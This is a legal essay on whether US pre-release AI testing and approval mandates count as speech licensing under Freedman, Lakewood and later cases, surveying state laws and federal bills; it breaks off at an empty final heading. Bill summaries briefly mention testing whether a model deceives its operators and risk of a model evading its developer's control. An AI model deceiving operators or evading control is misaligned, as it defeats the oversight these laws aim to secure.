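# Pre-release AI testing mandates as speech licensing under Freedman and Lakewood

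## Why does it matter whether a testing rule counts as a licence to speak?

Pre-release testing mandates require an artificial intelligence (AI) model to be tested for specified dangers before its developer makes it available to others. Some leave the developer free to release the model once the tests are over. Others contain an approval requirement, which makes release unlawful until an official or a designated body consents. American regulators already run approval systems for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and the makers of these products do not normally claim a free-speech right to sell them unapproved. AI developers might claim one, because a language model produces mostly text and the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts are especially hostile to laws that require official permission before speaking. If a testing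 rule is such a law, a court will examine its procedure as well as its purpose, and may strike it down for its procedure alone.

### Models, weights and release

The mandates mostly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training such a model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, that then determine what it outputs.

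*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach the public, both of which count as release. The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private, run their models on their own servers and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and users run the models directly.

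A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can block the relevant requests or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, however, it has lost control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. For a regulator, this is the practical case for tests before release over penalties after it. Mark and Scher (2025), who write from two AI safety organisations and favour approval rules, make the stronger argument in *Governing AI R&D* that with a system more capable than people, a response after the event may come too late. Where speech is concerned, American judges start from the opposite preference, which is to let people speak first and let the state punish them afterwards if they have broken the law.

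### Permission beforehand and punishment afterwards

A prior restraint is a government act that forbids expression before it occurs. The historical example is English press licensing. According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, an annotation to the Constitution, every press and printer in England needed a licence until 1695, and nobody could publish without the approval of state or church authorities. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whose *Commentaries* were widely read in founding-era America, defined the liberty of the press as freedom from such restraints. Under his definition, the government could still punish a writer for what he published.

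The Supreme Court first dealt with a prior restraint in Near v. Minnesota (1931). A 1925 Minnesota statute let courts close down any "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. According to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*, Jay Near and Howard Guilford's *Saturday Press* mixed antisemitic abuse with accusations that the Minneapolis police were conniving with gangsters, and its stories led to one gangster's conviction. A state court permanently enjoined the paper under the statute, and the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that it was "of the essence of censorship" to suppress a paper unless its publisher could satisfy a judge that his charges were true and his motives good. Hughes did not excuse the *Saturday Press*, but he said the remedy for its wrongs was the law of libel,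 applied after publication.

The timing matters because a prior restraint keeps speech from the public while officials or judges decide whether it is lawful, even if they eventually find that it is. The Supreme Court has called this the special vice of a prior restraint, as Justia reports. When the state instead punishes speech afterwards, the public has already heard it, and the defendant gets a trial before any penalty. The Court presumes prior restraints invalid and puts a heavy burden on the government to justify them.

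The presumption has exceptions. Hughes allowed that a government could stop the publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime, and could also restrain obscenity and incitement to violence. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court refused to stop the press from publishing classified documents on the Vietnam War, yet at least five justices accepted that some restraint of publication would be constitutional. Justice Potter Stewart's condition was that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The troopship exception somewhat helps the case for AI testing, since sinking a ship and copying a model's weights are both irreversible. But the danger of publishing a sailing date is obvious in advance, whereas nobody knows whether a particular model is dangerous before it is tested. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent supports a prior restraint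 based on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

Justice Pierce Butler, dissenting in Near, thought that the restraints Blackstone condemned were those imposed by an administrative licenser with arbitrary power, and that a court injunction issued after proper proceedings was different. The majority took a wider view of prior restraint. If releasing an AI model is speech, a requirement that an agency approve models before release would be a prior restraint even on Butler's narrow view, because the agency would decide before any judge had heard the matter.

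### The O'Brien test and the levels of scrutiny

Most laws that hinder expression regulate conduct that people occasionally engage in to make a point, which makes them very different from press licensing. The leading case on such laws is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). On 31 March 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates in front of a crowd on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. O'Brien told the jury that he had wanted other people to reconsider their positions on the draft and the armed forces. Congress had made it a crime in 1965 to knowingly destroy or mutilate a certificate, and O'Brien argued that the law, as applied to him, punished symbolic speech.

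The Court was willing to assume that burning the card had a communicative element. It upheld the conviction all the same, and set four conditions for a regulation that burdens speech only incidentally:

- The regulation is within the government's constitutional power.
- It furthers an important or substantial governmental interest.
- That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
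- The restriction on speech is no greater than the interest makes essential.

The draft-card law met all four. Congress has the power to raise armies. The certificates served as proof of registration, carried the address of the man's local board and reminded him to report changes, so the draft ran better if people kept them intact. The offence was the same whether a man burned his card alone or before a crowd, and Chief Justice Earl Warren compared the statute to one against destroying drivers' licences. O'Brien also argued that Congress had really meant to suppress protest, but the U.S. Supreme Court would not strike down an otherwise valid statute because of an alleged motive. A developer who challenged a testing mandate under O'Brien would likewise gain little by quoting a legislator's hostile remarks.

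The O'Brien test is a form of intermediate scrutiny. Courts most often review laws restricting speech under either that standard or a stricter one, called strict scrutiny. The choice usually depends on whether the law is content-based, meaning that its application depends on what someone says. The sign ordinance in Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015) was content-based. The Congressional Research Service's *Refining Reed* explains that the town restricted temporary directional signs more heavily than political signs, and political signs more heavily than "ideological" ones. An official had to read a sign to know which rule applied. A limit on the volume of music at a park bandshell is content-neutral because it is the same for every song.

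To defend a content-based law, the government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. A content-neutral law need only serve an important or substantial interest without being substantially broader than necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, places O'Brien under this second standard, so the fourth O'Brien condition is looser than the word "essential" suggests. Two qualifications in the guide matter for AI. A court may find a law content-based because of its design or purpose, even if the text looks neutral. Under either standard, the government also needs evidence. To justify a preventive restriction, it must show that the problem is serious and real and that the measure will materially help solve it.

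### One statute, two lines of cases

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to release a frontier model until a federal agency has tested whether it can help people make biological weapons and has approved the release.

If a court treats release as conduct and applies O'Brien, the government can meet two of the test's four conditions, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and preventing a biological attack is clearly an important interest. The developer has better arguments on the other two. It could argue that the interest is related to expression, because the feared harm comes from what the model tells people. It could also argue that the rule fits the danger poorly, since it might cover models too weak to help a weapon-maker, or the agency might learn as much by testing without delaying release. These arguments concern the danger and how well the rule addresses it. If the government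 wins on them, the First Amendment challenge fails without the court having to consider how the agency will carry out the rule.

If the court instead treats the approval as a licence to speak, the government still has to justify the rule, and the court also examines who decides, by what standard, how fast and with what review. Suppose the statute lets the agency approve a model when it is "satisfied that release is in the public interest", sets no deadline and provides for no appeal. An official could refuse one company's model because it explains how to culture a pathogen, and another's because its answers about immigration annoy the administration, and no judge could reliably tell the two refusals apart. The official could also not reply at all, and a year's delay is in practice a refusal, because competitors will have overtaken the model by then.

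The licensing cases address these possibilities. Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which concerned a state board that screened films, requires safeguards against delay and unreviewed refusal. City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988), which concerned a mayor's power over permits for newspaper racks, forbids unbridled discretion, meaning power to grant or refuse permission without standards definite enough for a court to check. The imaginary statute could fail under both cases even if every judge agreed that the danger was grave and that the agency's tests detected it well.

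Some approval requirements could still survive. Courts have long accepted permit systems for parades and meetings where the official may consider only time, place and manner, according to Justia, and a legislature could repair the defects in the example with a deadline, a list of criteria and a right to go to court. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept approval rules for AI, partly because they think the procedural nature of approval supplies enough safeguards on its own. That seems too quick, because an approval system has only the deadlines and criteria that its statute gives it. The aircraft, drug and nuclear regulators they offer as models did not have to design their procedures around applicants' free-speech rights.

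The licensing cases apply only if releasing a model is speech or is closely tied to speech, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on that. Vagle calls it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model but not the weights, which they liken to the machine-readable form of a computer program. If they are right, access through an API may have a stronger claim to protection than published weights, even though a regulator's mistakes matter most when weights are published.

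### The order of the questions

A court would probably proceed in roughly the following order, which adapts the sequence in the Congressional Research Service guide:

1. Does the law restrict speech, or conduct closely tied to speech? If it does neither, the government needs at most a rational basis for it.
2. Is the speech of a protected kind? Most private speech is, but fraud, defamation and a few other historical categories are not.
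3. Is the law content-based or content-neutral?
4. Must the speaker get permission first? If so, the court looks at the official's standards and at the procedure, and it demands more of the procedure when the law is content-based or the official's discretion is broad.
5. Is the government's interest strong enough, and does the law fit it closely enough, for the level of scrutiny that applies?

Courts do not always follow this order. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how the rules on prior restraint fit with the levels of scrutiny, and warns that which test applies may depend on how the parties and judges frame the case. A court can also skip the first question, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in TikTok v. Garland (2025). The Court assumed without deciding that a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States burdened expression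 enough to call for heightened scrutiny, then upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. A judge who found a testing mandate sound in both purpose and procedure could likewise uphold it without deciding whether releasing a model is speech.

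## Which American laws and bills would make a release wait?

American testing laws and bills differ greatly in how far they would delay a release. By early December 2026, only states had enacted such laws, and those laws leave the decision to release with the developer. In Congress, several proposals would send in outside auditors or let an official stop a release, and one bill would forbid release by any developer that had not taken part in a federal testing programme. Congress has passed none of them. In June 2026, the executive branch acted without new legislation, through an export order and Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews.

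### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it checks its models for severe dangers and what it does about them. Duties of this kind do not require a developer to get anyone's consent before releasing a model.

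SB 53 ties one duty to release. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. If the report is ready, the developer can publish it and release the model on the same day, and no official has to read the report first. The duty to report incidents mostly applies after release. New York allows 72 hours, while California's deadlines vary with severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

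In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed permission to deploy. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the state attorney general could have sued those that broke the rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition.

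### Outside auditors and federal registration

The main House proposal began as a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it with four colleagues in June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and would fine violations at up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It took much from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of a frontier model largely matches the states': a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The draft also provides for "independent verification organizations", which the *Section-by-Section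 Summary* from Obernolte's office lists among the defined terms.

The same six members then sponsored a bill confined to frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Trahan put out a revised version on 19 November; the terms given here are those of the July text. The duties grow with the size of the company:

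- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments "before, or concurrently with," deploying it. Publishing the weights of a model that customers could previously reach only through an API may call for a new report.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year.
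- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain an independent verification organization, which is a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce.

The registration clause bans release on its face, since a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and does not describe any model. A developer renews it once a year, or sooner if the details change. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the statements, but the bill does not expressly allow that official to reject one because of what a model can do. Releasing a model without a statement on file carries a fine of $10,000 a day, far below the bill's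 other fines.

The annual audit does not hold up a release either. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, and the developer publishes the findings with redactions. The developer can also keep releasing models throughout the verification organization's broader review. At least every six months, the organization must judge whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organization recommends corrective action, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do. The organization then has seven days to give an opinion on that response, and a report on the exchange must reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original assessment.

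The bill imposes fines for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or respond to it, but does not expressly impose one for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary must also make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might turn a recommendation into an order. However, the phrase appears in a list of rules for overseeing assessors and is followed by a reference to loss of licence, so it may cover only an assessor's failings.

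The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, expressly including any requirement to obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model. If it passed, a state could no longer set up an approval system for catastrophic risks. The override of state law would have expired after three years under the June draft, but it has no end date in the July bill.

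Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October 2026 that would give the government a larger role in testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards, government and outside testers would examine covered models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while outside groups tested whether it deceives its operators. The framework has no legislative text, so it is unclear whether a model could go on sale before its first tests were finished. The aide said enforcement was still to be worked out and might include civil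 or criminal penalties.

### Power to block a release

The FRONTIER Act's second mechanism is much stronger and applies to every frontier developer. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Release would be lawful until the Secretary acted, but the Secretary could act before or after release.

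A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have done one of several things, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risk from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself apparently doesn't have to be close. The Secretary could argue that a model able to help with a weapon that takes three years to build presents such a risk today.

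The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The developer has ten days after being served to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The order lapses no later than 45 days after service unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times on new findings.

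The developer generally cannot challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final one. The bill makes an exception for a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether that covers a developer who accepts the section but argues that a particular order violates its right to free speech. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for its judgment. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. To win, the developer must show that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A developer that releases the model anyway faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years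 in prison.

Much less is known about the Senate proposal, which Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. They had published no text by 14 September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Reuters report of 11 September that described the terms from unnamed sources. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

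On 19 November three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That condition sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act's because it refers to the danger itself, but a statutory definition could widen it. The announcement promises due process but doesn't name the official who would use the authority or the court that would review it. Maloy said companies should be able to show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use",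 which could mean anything from a published report to a required test. Unlike the other two proposals, the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, deals mainly with models already in use. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down, and could pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Such an order would not reach copies of published weights.

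### Compliance as a condition of deployment

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is the bill that comes closest to an approval requirement, and the oldest of the federal proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy needs for the programme, including the training data, code and weights. The bill provides that "No person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system" in interstate or foreign commerce "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", which contains those two duties. The fine for a violation would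 be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

How long a release would have to wait depends on the meaning of "participate", which the bill does not define. On a narrow reading, a developer participates by enrolling and supplying what the Secretary requests. It could then release the model before the tests were finished, or after the model had done badly on them. On a broad reading, a developer has not participated until the department finishes its tests, so the release would have to wait for them, and the bill sets no time limit on testing.

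The rest of the text mostly favours the narrow reading. The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions. It must "offer" testing and give each participant a formal report on the risks found, but the bill does not set a pass mark or expressly bar release after a bad report. Within 360 days the Secretary must send Congress a plan that recommends, among other things, "certification procedures" and "licensing requirements", which would be odd if the bill had already created a licence. The argument for the broad reading is that a ban on deployment achieves little if a developer can avoid it just by signing up. An official who took that view could hold back a model by repeatedly asking for more material, since the developer must provide what is "necessary to carry out the program" and the bill provides no way to settle disputes over what that covers.

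The programme also measures the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" that extend well beyond weapons. These include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The ban covers releasing open-source systems and giving anyone outside the company access. Read literally, that could include access for a private tester whom the developer had asked to look for dangers before launch. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation.

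### The terms side by side

The table gives the terms that matter most to a developer waiting to release a model. "Blank" means a published bill contains no term on the point. "Not settled" means no bill text exists yet and the published description does not supply the term.

| Measure and status | What triggers the duty | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | If the agency does nothing | Court review |
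|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315: law | Developing or deploying a frontier model | The developer | The developer's own framework | None for official consent | Release goes ahead | No official decision on release to review |
| FRONTIER Act, reports, audits and registration: bill | Deploying a frontier model; further duties by company size | The developer, after any outside advice | Compliance with its framework; for the largest firms, benefits outweighing catastrophic risk | Report by the time of deployment; audit yearly; assessment at least every six months | Release goes ahead once the developer has filed and paid | No official decision on release to review |
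| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders: bill | A finding or preliminary determination of risk | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | No order means release is lawful; an existing order lapses | Federal court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
| Cantwell framework: outline | Falling under NIST standards | NIST sets standards; decision on release not settled | To be written by NIST | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
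| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar: unpublished draft, as reported in September | The government judges a model unsafe | The government; which official is not settled | "Unsafe", otherwise not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Federal court; how strictly it would review is not settled |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency authority: outline | A dangerous model | Not settled | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
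| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: bill | Deploying a system above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Secretary of Energy runs the tests; who judges compliance is blank | Participation and supply of materials; pass mark blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

General administrative law would fill some gaps in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, a developer can usually ask a court to set aside an agency's final decision or to order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. These rights are of limited use to a company waiting to launch, because the department may never issue anything that counts as a final decision, and the Act sets no number of days after which delay becomes unreasonable. A developer that preferred the narrow reading could release the model and defend that reading in court, but it would owe at least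 $1 million a day if it lost.

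## What did Freedman require, and how have later cases changed it?

A developer that released a model without permission and then challenged the statute would be doing much what Freedman, a Baltimore cinema owner, did in the 1960s. Maryland made it a crime to show a film without a licence from its State Board of Censors. To challenge that law, Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the Board. The state conceded that the film met its standards and that the Board would have licensed it, but the Maryland courts still upheld his conviction. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and confirmed that someone prosecuted for not having a licence may challenge the licensing scheme, even if he could have obtained a licence by applying.

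### Submission and the Times Film case

Freedman could not argue that Maryland had no right to see films in advance, because the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected that argument four years earlier in *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961). In that case, a distributor applied for a permit to show *Don Juan* in Chicago and paid the fee, but refused to submit the film for examination. The city denied the permit for that reason alone. The distributor claimed that a city could never insist on seeing a film before its first showing, even if the film was the worst kind of pornography or an incitement to riot, and that the authorities could only prosecute afterwards. Five justices disagreed, reasoning that the Constitution does not guarantee every film at least one showing because it does not protect obscenity.

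The Times Film majority did not rule on the city's standards or procedure, because the distributor had not challenged them, and it said it was "dealing only with motion pictures". Chief Justice Warren, who dissented with three colleagues, knew of no principle that would let a government censor films but not newspapers, books or speeches. An AI regulator could cite Times Film to show that a duty to submit a model is not void merely because it applies before release. A developer would reply that the majority had confined its ruling to films.

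### Maryland's procedure and the three safeguards

Freedman accepted Times Film and challenged the process that followed submission. The Board had to reject films that were obscene or that tended, in its judgment, "to debase or corrupt morals or incite to crimes", but it had no deadline for deciding. After a refusal, an exhibitor could ask two or more members of the Board to re-examine the film, then appeal to a Baltimore court, and then to Maryland's highest court. The film could not be shown during this process. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final ruling in the film's favor after six. Maryland's highest court had reversed the Board in every reported case, so the delays were keeping lawful films from the public.

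Justice William Brennan's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in Freedman allowed a state to require that films be submitted for review only if its procedure included certain safeguards. Later opinions usually count three of them.

The censor must start the court case and prove that the film is unprotected expression. A state already bears both burdens when it prosecutes someone for obscenity. Maryland's system instead made the exhibitor persuade the officials and, if that failed, sue them. "Because the censor's business is to censor", Brennan wrote, a board may well be less responsive than an independent court to the interest in free expression. For that reason, only a judge can impose a final ban, and only after hearing both sides.

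Any restraint before a judge rules must be brief and do no more than preserve the status quo, which for a new film means leaving it unshown. The statute, or an authoritative court interpretation of it, must give the censor a specified brief period to license the film or go to court. The restraint can then last only for the shortest fixed period that lets a court decide properly. Maryland's law allowed the state to convict an exhibitor for showing a film after the Board had refused it, even if no court had found the film obscene.

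The procedure must also assure a prompt final decision by a court. An official refusal discourages an exhibitor even after a temporary ban has run out, and Brennan thought film exhibitors were easily discouraged. One film might earn a cinema too little to justify a long lawsuit. The distributor also had little reason to sue, because it could show the film freely almost everywhere else; only four states and a handful of cities had active censorship laws. If nobody challenges a refusal, the censor's decision is final in practice, even where the law allows an appeal.

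Brennan cited as a model a New York procedure for stopping sales of obscene books. It imposed no restraint until a judge had found the book obscene. The hearing took place one day after the two sides filed their pleadings, and the judge had to rule within two days of its end. Brennan set no rigid time limits for films. He noted that cinemas schedule them well ahead, so a state could take submissions early enough to finish any court case before the planned opening.

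Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed with the result but would have forbidden all film censorship, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". The majority did not go that far, so Maryland could keep its Board. The state revised its statute and continued censoring films until 1981, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*.

### How long is too long?

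Chicago's film ordinance, unlike Maryland's, set a deadline for almost every step. The police superintendent had three days to inspect a film and three more to decide. An exhibitor had seven days to appeal a refusal to a board, which had 15 days to review the film and another 15 to hold a hearing. If the board also refused, it had to ask a court for an injunction within ten days of the hearing. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court put the whole process at 50 to 57 days and held that this was too long for a city to take before going to court.

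The ordinance also failed because, although a local court rule required a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer, nothing required the judge to decide the case promptly afterwards. The trial judge disliked even the five-day rule and talked of having it changed, saying that injured people's lawsuits mattered more than those of "bleeding hearts".

Three years later the Court accepted a total of 74 days. In United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs (1971), customs agents had seized photographs from the luggage of Milton Luros, who was returning from Europe and meant to put at least some of them in an illustrated edition of the *Kama Sutra*. The customs statute told the government to go to court after a seizure but set no time limits. The Court interpreted the statute to require the government to start the case within 14 days of the seizure and the trial court to decide it within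 60 days after that. Delays that the importer causes do not count.

The two rulings are consistent when the same stage of each process is compared. Chicago's process took 50 to 57 days before a judge became involved, while the customs limit for that stage is 14 days. The justices took both customs limits from past cases, many of which the government had completed within those limits. They thought a total of 74 days was reasonable for importers, who were used to a slow process. They warned that the permissible limits may vary with the context and that a film censor might have to act faster.

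The customs case also shows when a court will add missing deadlines to a statute. A federal court can give a binding interpretation of a federal statute but not of a state's law, so the justices could not save the Maryland or Chicago schemes. They felt able to add time limits to the customs law because senators had demanded prompt court rulings when they debated it in 1930. Earlier in 1971, in Blount v. Rizzi, they had refused to save a federal postal law on obscene mail. The Court would have had to rewrite that law completely, because it left the user of the mails to seek judicial review and did not authorise the agency to seek it.

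The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which sets no time limit on federal testing, might therefore survive a court challenge if Congress showed that it wanted quick results. A judge would still need a basis for setting the number of days, and a new testing programme would have no long record of past cases to draw on.

### Refusal of a theatre

The next important case extended Freedman beyond censorship boards that could ban a work outright. In October 1971 a promoter applied to stage the musical *Hair* for six days at the Tivoli, a theatre leased by the city of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The board that managed the theatre rejected the show, saying it would not be "in the best interest of the community". None of its members had seen *Hair* or read the script. The promoter sued within days. A judge quickly held a preliminary hearing but did not review the merits until April 1972. After a three-day hearing,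 an advisory jury and the judge found the show obscene.

In *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment without deciding whether *Hair* was obscene. The promoter had to go to court itself and waited more than five months for a ruling on the merits. It also lost the dates it wanted, which the majority counted as a change to the status quo. These procedural defects were enough to decide the case, whatever standard the board had applied, even though the board controlled only its own theatres and the promoter might have hired a private one.

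Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion also describes what makes an approval a prior restraint. The board did not grant permission routinely, and its decision required "the exercise of judgment, and the formation of an opinion", a phrase Blackmun took from a 1940 case about permits for religious fundraising. This description would cover an official who reads a model's test results and decides whether the model is too dangerous. It fits an official who only checks that a developer has filed its test report much less well.

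Justice Byron White objected to the ruling because two lower courts had found, after a full trial, that *Hair* violated Tennessee law, and he thought it very odd to reverse them over the procedure used before the trial. Justice Douglas thought the majority had done too little, and dismissed the safeguards as "a few procedural band-aids" on a system that he believed should not exist.

### Licences for businesses

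In the earlier cases, officials judged particular films, photographs or shows. In 1986 Dallas adopted an ordinance that instead required a licence for every "sexually oriented business", from adult bookshops and cinemas to escort agencies. The chief of police had to approve a licence within 30 days, but only if the health, fire and building departments had first approved the premises, and those departments had no deadline. Applicants could not compel an inspection, though the city's lawyer told the justices that the city gave them the inspectors' telephone numbers.

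In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held the city's licensing scheme invalid for businesses that dealt in protected speech, but they split evenly over how much of Freedman applied. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's lead opinion, joined in this part by two colleagues, kept two safeguards, a definite and reasonable time limit for the licensing decision and the possibility of prompt judicial review. Dallas had provided neither. Its scheme set a 30-day limit, but an inspector could postpone the decision indefinitely.

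O'Connor dropped the requirement that the government go to court and prove its case, for two reasons. First, Dallas was checking each applicant's general qualifications, not judging the content of any book or film, and she regarded this as a routine administrative task that was not presumptively unlawful. Second, she reasoned that a shop that cannot open without a licence has a strong incentive to sue, whereas a distributor might give up on a single film.

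Brennan, who had written Freedman, wrote for the other three justices in the six and would have required all the safeguards. He relied on Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), in which the Court had applied Freedman to licences for professional charity fundraisers. The officials in Riley did not have to judge anyone's speech either, and the fundraisers' livelihoods depended on the licence, so both of O'Connor's distinctions would have covered them. In Brennan's view, being unable to speak is the same harm whatever reason the official gives. His argument about Riley seems stronger, although O'Connor answered that Riley had not settled which safeguards a licensing scheme needs.

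White disagreed with both groups. According to LexPlug's case summary, *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas*, he thought the Freedman safeguards did not apply because the ordinance was a content-neutral rule about the side effects of such businesses. The Court later exempted content-neutral permits for events in public parks from those safeguards in Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002).

O'Connor's opinion had only three votes, but the justices treated it as their starting point in City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts (2004). Littleton, Colorado, required adult bookshops to have a licence, and its officials typically had about 40 days to decide on an application. Z.J. Gifts never applied. It opened a shop within 500 feet of a church and a day care centre, which the zoning rules forbade, and sued, arguing that state law did not guarantee a quick court decision if the city refused a licence. The shop stayed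 open throughout the case.

The city mainly argued that an applicant needs only prompt access to a court. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because an applicant who can file a case quickly but waits years for the result still cannot speak. But it also held that Colorado's ordinary court procedure was good enough, and it withdrew any suggestion in the Dallas case that such a licence needs Freedman's special timetable. Judges can speed up urgent cases, and the Court presumed they would when free speech was at stake. An applicant who suffers undue delay can still bring a claim about that particular case.

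Much of this depended on the simplicity of Littleton's rules. The ordinance listed eight grounds for refusal, such as being underage, giving false information, owing taxes or having certain recent convictions. A court can check such facts quickly. The grounds had nothing to do with what a shop sold, and some applicants would always qualify, so the same books would probably remain on sale somewhere in town. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but worried that other courts would extend the ruling too far. He wrote that the mere possibility of a prompt decision is usually enough when the criteria are neutral, but "emphatically insufficient" when a censor must consent to the speech.

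### Is an AI approval requirement more like film censorship or a business licence?

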